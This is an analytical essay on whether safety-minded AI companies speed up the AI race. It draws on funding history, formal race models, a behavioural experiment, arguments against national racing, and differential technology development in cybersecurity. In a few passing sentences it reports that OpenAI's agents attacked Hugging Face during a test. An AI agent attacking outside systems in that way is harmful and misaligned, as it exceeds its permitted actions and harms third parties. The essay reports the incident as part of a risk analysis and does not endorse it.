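Frontier AI is expensive, so a careful company has to raise money like any other. A reader of *Anthropic Core Views on AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the company had released Claude, since doing so seemed likely only to intensify the race. Another recalled that the first limited release came about two months after Anthropic's biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed, and about a month before Google invested. Google put in $300 million. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic needed a product to attract investors.

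By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to sell shares to the public. Reuters reports that Anthropic announced its confidential filing on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later. A company that makes AI seem safe as well as profitable may attract some money that would otherwise have gone into property or government bonds. That money speeds up AI more than money that would have gone to another AI company anyway, which adds little speed.

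The same distinction applies to staff. White, in *Activity tagged "Anthropic"*, quotes a commentator who thinks that OpenAI lost huge amounts of talent to Anthropic, where researchers can build extremely powerful AI and still see themselves as people who care about its dangers. An engineer who moves from one company to the other may not speed up the field much, but someone who would otherwise have avoided AI development speeds it up more. Carlsmith came from a funder rather than a rival, so he was new to the industry. His work on Claude's character could make the model both safer and more pleasant to use, and it is hard to say which effect is larger.

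Critics also worry that careful companies reassure the public. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Voters may not demand a law if such marketing makes them think companies are handling the problem well. Anthropic's opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with this worry, though its first safety policy also helped prepare the way for later state laws.

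Anthropic's employees have recently made alarming public statements. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the public responses to Coxon's resignation, such as Hubinger's, more shocking than the resignation itself. Such statements from a company's own staff may increase support for regulation, although the company's products also make regulation more necessary.

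### Can safety work make the eventual disaster worse?

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne go further than the other critics and argue that safety measures can be dangerous even when they work. For example, a rock climber who is certain to fall might ask for chalk when she is four feet up. Giving it to her would improve her grip, so she would climb higher before falling and might die instead of breaking a few bones.

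Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the power we should expect AI to have at that first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

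It follows that we shouldn't provide safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't grow more dangerous over time. It also doesn't seem to apply to measures that limit how powerful AI gets, since those don't fit premise 3. The paper mentions bans on some research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences.

Cappelen et al. consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen et al. answer that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control gets harder to achieve, while destruction takes no precision. Even if AI helps with safety as much as it adds to the danger, danger will sometimes outpace safety, and a lapse does more damage when AI is more powerful. These points suggest that lasting safety is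 difficult, but they don't show that failure is certain.

Others want to limit the harm if AI goes wrong, as nets and cushions would for a falling climber. The authors reply that mitigation is just as fallible as prevention and that some losses, such as deaths, are irreversible. They concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because a climber can use them to climb and also grab them as she falls. Good containment might similarly help AI development advance and limit the harm from failures.

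The third kind of reply is that the first failure isn't all that matters. If terrorists plan to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, saving the village makes their first successful attack bigger, but we should obviously still save it. The authors accept this example but answer that nobody can be sure a final AI catastrophe will come regardless, and that a smaller disaster might make people prevent a larger one. They add that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, so the catastrophe could come sooner.

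The argument depends on whether safety work lowers the expected damage. Let D be the damage from a large, late disaster and d the damage from a small, early one. Suppose that without safety work the early disaster happens, and that with probability s it leads people to prevent the late one. The expected damage is then d + (1 − s)D. Suppose that with safety work the early disaster doesn't happen, but the late one still does with probability q. The expected damage is then qD.

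If d is tiny compared with D, safety work is the better choice whenever 1 − q is greater than s, meaning that it is more likely to prevent the late disaster than an early disaster would have been. For example, safety work is better if it has a 30 percent chance of preventing the late disaster and an early disaster would have had a 10 percent chance. Under the first premise, failure is certain whatever we do. If the failure that safety work only postpones is the late disaster, q is 1, and any s above zero makes safety work the worse choice.

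We can't measure s, but minor incidents don't seem to have changed much so far. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and then resumed. The attack was much milder than the failures that Cappelen and his co-authors have in mind, and a disaster with thousands of deaths might lead to a permanent ban. Still, it would be reckless to give up safety work in the hope that people will learn the right lesson from a disaster.

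### The defenders' answers

Defenders of careful participation often say that one more participant makes little difference in a field that already has many. Christiano argues that safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI, that they aren't trying to speed it up, and that each extra worker adds less than the one before. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, without any safety motive.

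This defence works better for an engineer than for a founder. Thousands of people do AI research, but very few companies compete at the frontier, and in November 2022 a rumour about one of them changed OpenAI's plans. A second serious competitor probably adds much more speed than a tenth. The history of the transformer also gives the defence only mixed support. Alec Radford of OpenAI introduced the next step, which was to train transformers on large amounts of text before adapting them to particular tasks. He wasn't doing alignment research either, but he worked for a company that existed partly because its founders feared Google.

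Christiano also answers that avoiding RLHF would have delayed some progress and made it more abrupt when it came. People would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest once they saw what it could do, a form of overhang. He would rather the first AI able to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers already spending that much have less room to increase spending suddenly. He compares keeping AI unhelpful to slow its progress with opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

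He expects these effects to cancel most but not all of the benefit of the delay. A commenter replied that people could use the delay to decide not to rush afterwards. Early excitement may also create some of the overhang it is supposed to prevent. After ChatGPT's release, technology companies bought far more AI chips and manufacturers expanded production, which made more computing power available for the next jump.

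### Why nobody has measured the effect

Measuring the speed-up directly would require a second history in which Anthropic never existed or OpenAI never used RLHF. Internal records are the best substitute, since they can show what a company planned before it heard about a rival and what it did afterwards. Musk's lawsuit has made some of OpenAI's emails public. But even with a complete record of November 2022, we would learn only when ChatGPT would otherwise have come out. Estimating how that difference in timing affected the arrival of much more powerful AI would still take a lot of guesswork.

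A company could test the value of RLHF by training the same model with and without it, giving each version to a random group of customers, and seeing which they paid for. This would measure what RLHF is worth to a company today, but not what it was worth in 2022, when most people had never used a good chatbot and Google hadn't yet reacted to one. Companies could also ask new employees and investors what they would have done otherwise, though new employees have a reason to say they would have worked on AI anyway.

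A $10 billion effect on AI investment, the size Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, is possible but would be very hard to pick out if a hundred other causes had effects just as large. Christiano objected that if every event got that much credit, the effects would add up to far more than all the variation in investment. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that variation doesn't add up this way. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each shift it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

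## What do models of AI races say about entering and holding back?

Researchers can add a company to a mathematical model of an AI race, or slow one down, and work out what the others would do. Such a model can't measure how much a real company speeds up AI, but it can help identify which facts determine whether entering or holding back reduces harm, and how large an improvement would have to be to make up for the extra speed.

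### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

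A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. But in the one case in n where it would have won anyway, the cut raises the chance of disaster by ε. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that number is above 1, the team chooses complete safety. Adding teams therefore reduces safety, because a team that is less likely to win loses less by cutting safety.

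Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for e = 1 and µ = 2:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Here, extra teams and extra knowledge both increase the danger, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 10, the probability of disaster is then 1.3 percent for two teams but 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Less enmity always reduces the danger. In the middle column, halving enmity (e) cuts the risk for three teams from 50 to 25 percent.

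In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, how careful the leader is depends only on its lead over the second team. A close rival makes the leader reckless, which fits the story of OpenAI rushing out ChatGPT after hearing rumours about Claude. But the second team has this effect only because it might cut its own precautions to overtake. If everyone knew it never would, the leader could take full precautions and still win. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it follows from their set-up. It suggests that a careful company does less harm if its rivals believe promises such as Anthropic's pledge to pause, which it has since withdrawn.

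### What a racing company wants in return for a month

Gan's model, published in November 2026, deals with speed more directly. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe caused by any company ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a company's chances of winning it.

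A racing company accepts a month of delay only if the value of a month, the cumulative hazard it removes, is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

- N is the number of companies, here 3.
- r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a company minds getting its profits a month later. It is 0.25 percent.
- κ is how strongly the prize rewards arriving early. It is 0.075 per month, so a year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
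- π is the prize as a share of everything the companies stand to gain, here one half.

If only one company waits a month, it loses r through discounting and κ(N − 1)π/N through a lower chance of winning the prize. It removes only one Nth of the danger that would go away if everyone waited, because the other companies' models are as dangerous as before. The value of a month therefore has to be N times the company's loss, which gives the formula.

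With these numbers, the first term is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent a month. Under a common rule, all the companies wait together, so no company's chance of winning the prize changes, and the companies count all the danger they remove. They accept a month of delay if it is worth only 0.25 percent. If a month of delay would lower cumulative hazard by 0.05, the three companies would wait under a common rule, but none would wait alone.

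Gan works out how fast the companies would go:

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

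The common rule in the third row is close to a halt. The last row is closer to Amodei's "extra year or two" and leaves a much larger risk.

The 7.5 percent comes from an assumption rather than a measurement. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then chose κ to produce that share. The figure is therefore how much the prize would have to matter for companies to race this hard despite this much danger.

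The result also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a racing company accepts a month worth 1.7 percent, still about seven times what a common rule requires. Below about 12 percent, no value of κ works, because discounting and companies' disregard for each other's losses would already push research above one half. The model would therefore have to be changed to fit the surveyed AI researchers' median estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

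### When one company slows down

Gan finds that if one of the three companies cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, the level a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs a little, from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. A milder cut by one company also achieves a similar fraction of what the same cut by all three would. If one company cuts to 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe is 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do.

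Most of the 18-point fall comes from the restrained company itself, which accounts for a third of the danger in the model. If its rivals didn't react, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent. Their reaction is also uncertain. When a company slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too if the prize is large compared with their other profits, but speed up if it is small, and the baseline is exactly on the boundary between the two.

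Eighteen points is a lot for one company to achieve, but by Gan's formulas the company would finish about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to roughly one in eighty. It would also have no frontier models to study and little influence over anyone, which were the reasons for taking part. The company that goes down to 10 percent finishes about ten months behind and keeps about a one-in-five chance. So a careful company has to give up influence to show restraint, and the model includes only the benefits of restraint.

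In this model, the White House Accord doesn't slow the race because it sets no limit on speed, so each company still gains as much as before from going faster. Making the same terms compulsory wouldn't change that. The Accord's audits could still reduce risk by getting companies to do more safety research. If each company raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 53.6 percent. The risk would stay that high partly because companies would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, putting all of the remaining 75 percent into capability research. The same safety share combined with a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4.1 percent.

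If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and any company's progress would make everyone's models more dangerous, including its own. Each company would then want the same slow pace as under a common rule. Gan calls this an ideal case. A company that published after a delay would keep a head start during the delay, some research would stay secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever was published. Companies also seem unlikely to agree to immediate publication, since it would remove their hope of winning.

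### Would a careful newcomer make up for its own speed?

Two of Gan's results together give a rough way to judge a careful newcomer, though he doesn't use his model for this. In the model, adding a third company to a two-company race raises the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, from 53 to 75 percent, and shortens the race by about ten months, from about 28 to 18.

To cancel this, the newcomer would have to bring the risk with three companies back down to 53 percent. If all three companies spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety, the risk is almost that low, at 53.6 percent. But the newcomer would have to persuade both rivals to spend five times as much of their computing power on safety. If it gets everyone only to 10 percent, the risk is 67.5 percent, which is higher than if it had stayed out.

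A newcomer could instead publish discoveries that make everyone's safety research more productive. The risk for three racing companies is 59 percent if research becomes 50 percent more productive, and 44 percent if its productivity doubles. So the newcomer would have to make the whole field's safety research somewhat more than 50 percent more productive. Companies again respond by racing harder, which cancels roughly 26 to 34 percent of the gain.

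The comparison depends on an assumption about where the danger comes from. Gan assumes that, at a given speed, three companies together are no more dangerous than two, so all of the 22 points come from extra speed. If each company instead brings a fixed amount of danger of its own, a company that has almost stopped its research is much like one that never entered, so the risk with two companies is close to the 57 percent above. The third company then adds about 18 points, which it could cancel with a safety share somewhat below 25 percent.

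Later entrants add less risk. With four or five companies the risk is 81 percent, only six points higher than with three, because by then every company is already putting all available computing power into research. This supports Christiano's argument that each extra participant matters less than the one before, but it applies better to a company entering in 2026 than to Anthropic in 2021.

In Gan's model, the newcomer also brings its own chips, whereas a real one hires many of its researchers from rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and the danger rises. So an entrant can do harm even if it adds no resources to the industry. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though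 each expects that reaching AGI would leave it worse off.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that entry by a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. A government laboratory that doesn't need the prize could go slowly without worrying about investors, but Anthropic, which has just sold shares to the public, has investors to consider.

### Companies that can watch each other

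In Gan's model, a company picks one level of research and keeps it for the whole race. Real companies can slow down, see what happens and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no risk of disaster while the better model stays at or below the threshold. Above it, there is an ongoing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and this risk may grow the further the model is above the threshold.

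A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant level of danger that would make racing exactly as costly as the actual danger does:

- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms won't keep to a safe pace together.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or they may pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
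- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while.

For example, let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so that the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's calculations, the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead. If its rival is willing to pace after catching up, the leader can bring about permanent safety by slowing down. If the rival will race regardless, slowing down earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing. The loss is small, about 1.5 percent, but a firm that cares only about profit will still keep racing.

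This gives restraint much better prospects than Gan's model does, since two selfish firms can hold back without any law. It also gives a different answer about safety research. In Gan's model, better safety research makes companies race harder, because each month of delay then removes less danger. In this one, faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that stay at the threshold can still grow quickly. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.6, firms with g = 0.5 could end up either racing or pacing, but at g = 0.9 the racing equilibrium disappears. (If the hazard instead grows in proportion to the gap, racing can survive even very fast safety progress.)

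So we can't tell from theory alone whether a participant who improves safety research will make its rivals speed up or slow down. That depends on whether the rivals treat better safety as a reason to take more risks or as a limit they can respect without falling too far behind.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care about disaster only because it would end their profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else. A worried founder who replaces an indifferent one could therefore help, even without inventing anything. But the model has only two firms, so it doesn't show what happens when a worried founder starts a third.

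Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm's new models stay hidden for some time before release, the firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, pacing lasts only if this hidden period is short enough. Pacing fails regardless of the period's length when the danger is very low, and lasts regardless when the danger is high enough. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, provided they are allowed to tell rivals what they find.

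That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once and use what they know to work out how much safety they must give up to win, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continuously and can use it to check that nobody is cheating and respond if someone is. AI companies release new models every few months, which is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, although in November 2022 knowledge of a rival's progress evidently had the effect that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

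### People playing a race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a simple online version of the race. They recruited 471 participants and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and chose in every round between safe development, which moved the company one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and usually earned more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one.

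The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The probability of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions held. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60, but players chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in both groups, with a negligible standardised difference of 0.03. They also expected players' general willingness to gamble, measured separately, to predict their choices, but it didn't. In a group the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, a small to moderate difference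 of about a third of a standard deviation.

The danger mattered surprisingly little. Two players each earn about 59 points on average if both always choose safe development, but each can expect about 7 if both always choose unsafe development and the maximum risk is 90 percent.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player who had just chosen safe development had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of switching to unsafe development if the opponent had just chosen it. The finding in the title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third (p = 0.048). When first-round choices were left out, the effect was smaller (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

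The researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on them. The game also leaves out the most important feature of AI risk, which is harm to others, because a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk. Still, copying is what makes restraint worth trying in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If a company holds back, its rivals may show some restraint too, but they are likely to cut corners if it does.

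### The case against racing between countries

Governments use race arguments too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing isn't in any country's self-interest. They think racing is more dangerous than its supporters believe, because it raises the risk of an AI catastrophe and of nuclear war, and leaves safety research too little time to work. They also argue that winning may be worth less than people expect, and that countries can cooperate, and perhaps deter one another, at much lower risk than by racing.

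The main hoped-for benefit of racing is stopping an adversary from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an agreement to hold back would also prevent this.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that the United States might start a race and then lose it. They also argue that a race could lead to war. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side may misjudge who is stronger, and a country that fears a rival is about to pull ahead may attack first. They don't think China is determined to race to superintelligence yet, so an American race could prompt China to start racing too.

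In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for racing. The forum summary of *Against racing to AGI* quotes his claim that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and says he believes the free world's survival is at stake. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes another passage, in which he calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful".

The best reply to the case against racing builds on that doubt. People who agree that a treaty is better than a race can still disagree about what to do if the other side won't sign, or signs and cheats. In Grace's simple game, a player whose rival is certain to build does better by building too, unless the chance of destruction is above 90 percent. A government might also expect better terms if it negotiates while ahead.

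I find the case against racing stronger for a government that hasn't seriously tried to get an agreement, since it can't yet know that one is impossible. The case for racing gets stronger if real offers fail. Even then, it holds only if the winner can control what it has built, because an AI that nobody can control gives the winner no advantage over the loser. The case for racing is therefore most convincing to people who think the danger of losing control is fairly small.

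Neither side's argument applies directly to companies, which can't sign treaties or deter armies. A race between two American companies may also do little to keep either ahead of China if Chinese developers can copy their work.

### What the models leave out

Gan fixes safety effort at 5 percent of computing power unless he changes it by hand, partly because his model doesn't count customers' payments. Without those payments, a company that could choose freely would move the computing power it uses for customers into safety research. The model therefore shows what a 25 percent safety share would achieve, but not what would make a company adopt one.

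In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors choose their own level of safety, but more safety always makes them slower. Real safety research doesn't always slow developers down. Rivals will adopt a technique like RLHF without being persuaded, because it also improves their products.

Gan's inputs are also assumptions, and he chooses the size of the prize himself. If the race would take less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes companies settle on spending half their computing power on research. If he keeps κ at 0.075 for a race that short, they spend as much of it on research as they can. The direction of his results is more reliable than the numbers. In every case he calculated, more companies meant more risk, and a common rule did much better than an unregulated race.

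Companies in these models respond to a rival's speed but never copy its safety practices. The models therefore include most of the harm from an extra competitor but leave out the race to the top, which is much of the benefit that Anthropic hopes for. Adding it would require an estimate of how much rivals raise their safety effort when one company raises its own. The history of safety policies suggests that the effect is above zero, but no one has shown anything close to a fivefold increase at every company.

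## Can protective technologies be sped up more than dangerous ones?

AI progress consists of many separate inventions, though the race models treat it as one quantity that moves faster or slower. People may be able to change which inventions come first even if they can't change the overall pace. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, imagines a history in which vaccines came before long sea voyages. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come later, and thinks having them first would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

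A participant who could reorder AI progress like this would have a good answer to doubts about premise 4. Someone who brings dangerous systems forward by a month but brings protection against them forward by a year may well reduce harm.

### From Bostrom to Buterin

In 2002, Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Nielsen quotes Bostrom's examples. In biology, Bostrom wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors early, and biological weapons as late as possible. In nanotechnology, he wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. He considered an advance neutral for security if it helps attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country makes it and gains a lead over its enemies.

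Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into advice for governments and funders. They suggest looking for technologies that make other technologies less dangerous, and then changing which arrives first. Their forum summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, names three kinds of protective technology. The examples here are Sandberg's, who was one of the five authors:

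- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology, as carbon capture does for a coal plant.
- **Defensive technologies** reduce the harm without changing the basic technology, as seat belts and airbags do for cars.
- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

In AI, alignment research is a safety technology and a well-patched computer network is a defensive one. The approach requires foreseeing what a technology will do and being able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible, and they offer the approach as one way to generate policies rather than a replacement for other regulation.

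Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic name, "d/acc", in his essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralization or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Fortune (2023) describes the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin thinks delaying technology usually does great harm but that AI deserves unique care. His main addition to Bostrom's version is decentralization, which lets people defend themselves without giving a government or a company more power.

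According to 80,000 Hours, the startup investor Entrepreneur First has a defensive acceleration programme that pays founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in exchange for an option to invest $250,000 in their company. The programme then spends another 12 weeks helping them prepare to raise money. There seems to be no public measure of whether the resulting companies have made any attack harder.

### When protection can come first

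Solar power is good evidence that people can speed up a protective technology. Sandberg notes that the price of a solar module falls by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it to about a ninth. People kept developing solar power while it was still uncompetitive, partly because they worried about pollution and climate change. But that took decades, which is a long time compared with most forecasts of the AI transition.

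Encryption is a closer match for AI. Cryptographers already know that fully developed quantum computers will be able to crack nearly all of today's encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to install encryption that can withstand such attacks before those computers exist. The new encryption acts directly on the threat, improves on an existing technology and can spread widely, which Sandberg counts as favourable conditions.

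Funding protective technologies also has an advantage over banning dangerous ones. If many laboratories could build something harmful, it takes only one reckless laboratory to defeat a ban, whereas a protective technology may need only one wise funder to get built. For example, if ten funders each have an independent 20 percent chance of backing a good project, the chance that at least one does is 89 percent.

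Sandberg warns that this approach works less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and usually mixed. AI is a general-purpose technology, so it makes more sense to ask about particular uses of it.

### Finding flaws in software

Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". An AI that is good at finding software flaws can help a company fix them or help a criminal break in.

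A software company defending its products has some advantages over attackers. It has the source code, can check a program before selling it, and needs to write each patch only once for all its customers. But it has to fix every serious flaw, while an attacker needs to find only one. It must also make sure that a patch doesn't break anything, which attackers rarely worry about. Customers then have to install the patch. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through Windows computers that were still missing a patch Microsoft had released about two months earlier.

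A simple model shows how much a head start helps. Suppose a company gets the AI first and takes a month to find a flaw and release a patch. After that, half of the remaining unpatched machines install it every h months. Attackers get an equally good AI L months after the company did, and find the same flaw immediately. If L is at least one month, the average machine is exposed for this many months:

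(h/ln 2)·2^(−(L − 1)/h)

The second factor is the share of machines still unpatched when the attackers arrive, and h/ln 2 is how much longer an unpatched machine stays that way on average. With no head start, the average exposure is 1 + h/ln 2, because every machine is also vulnerable while the company writes the patch. Some results, in months of exposure:

| Time for half the machines to install the patch | No head start | 3-month head start | 6-month head start |
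|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 3 months | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 |

A three-month head start removes 85 percent of the exposure when customers install patches quickly, but only 29 percent when they are slow. The inputs are invented, but they illustrate where effort is most useful. With slow customers and a three-month head start, exposure would fall from 6.9 months to 6.1 if a better AI let the company release its patch immediately instead of after a month. If customers instead installed patches twice as fast, exposure would fall to 2.7 months. Automatic updates and money to replace old hospital equipment may therefore protect more people than a better AI would.

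The head start may also be shorter than it looks, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch fixed. An AI that reads code well would make this comparison faster. If attackers can do it immediately, customers who are slow to install the patch are exposed for 8.7 months on average, no matter how long the attackers wait for an AI of their own.

Each new model may also find flaws that the last one missed. Suppose every model finds an equally large batch of new flaws, and every six months half of the machines still missing a patch install it. If a new model comes out once a year, the average machine has about 1.4 batches of unpatched flaws just after each release. If one comes out every three months, it has about 3.7. So the overall pace still matters, even when defenders get each model first.

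Giving defenders early access to new models works much better against misuse than against loss of control, because a head start against criminals may give no protection against the AI itself. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, they were running on a frontier model that most defenders could not yet use. Only earlier models could have helped Hugging Face prepare.

### Who decides what counts as protection?

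Inventors are poor judges of their work's effects. When Hiram Maxim was asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he said it would make war impossible. Outside experts can be wrong too. In the 1960s, officials told the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev that his research on surfaces that don't reflect radar had no significant military value. The censors let him publish it, and American engineers used it to design a stealth bomber.

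Nielsen thinks the difficulty of telling protective technologies from dangerous ones is a major problem for the idea of speeding up the protective ones more. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom has listed some forms of geoengineering, deliberate changes to the Earth's climate, among the technologies people shouldn't develop, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Bostrom considered surveillance protective in 2002, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

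Sandberg replies that prediction is often unreliable but sometimes easy. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary bomb, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. The effects of a technology are also easier to predict when it improves gradually or spreads slowly. Such predictions help a funder choose between a vaccine and a more contagious virus, but not between two AI models that can both write software.

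One way around the problem is to design tools that attackers can't easily use. *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether technologies could be made to work only for defence. A flaw-finding service might, for example, accept code only from people who can prove that they maintain it. That would help protect a bank's private software, but it would do less for open-source programs, because attackers can read the code and run another model on it.

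When it is unclear which technologies are protective, people can apply the label to whatever they already wanted to build. In 2002, Bostrom argued for getting superintelligence early because of its protective value. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective, although he has come to think it may be essential for protection. The principle of favoring protective technologies can therefore support both racing to build superintelligence and trying to stop it.

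In his account of markets, companies supply safety well when customers bear the harm immediately and can see it, as in an airliner crash. They supply too little when the harm is slow, is hard to trace or falls on other people. This suggests that a worried funder should be suspicious of a protective project that customers would gladly pay for anyway, since it probably needs less help and is more likely to increase demand for AI. RLHF would have been a borderline case. Sandberg adds that a project's lack of glamour is often a good sign, which favours patching old hospital computers over founding a frontier company.

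### Does general progress swamp the difference?

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a model in which faster progress automatically benefits defence. In this model, large organisations have the newest capabilities and use them for protection, while the small organisations that might attack are T years behind. If capabilities grow at a yearly rate g, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is proportional to (1 + g)^T. With a ten-year lag, doubling growth from 3 to 6 percent raises this factor from 1.34 to 1.79.

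AI may shrink this advantage by helping small groups catch up. If it gives them half the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the same doubling raises the ratio only from 1.15 to 1.28. The model also assumes that the lag stays at ten years while science speeds up. If copying speeds up as much as discovery and the lag falls to five years, the ratio stays at 1.34 and faster science doesn't help defence. The large organisations might not be safe either, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

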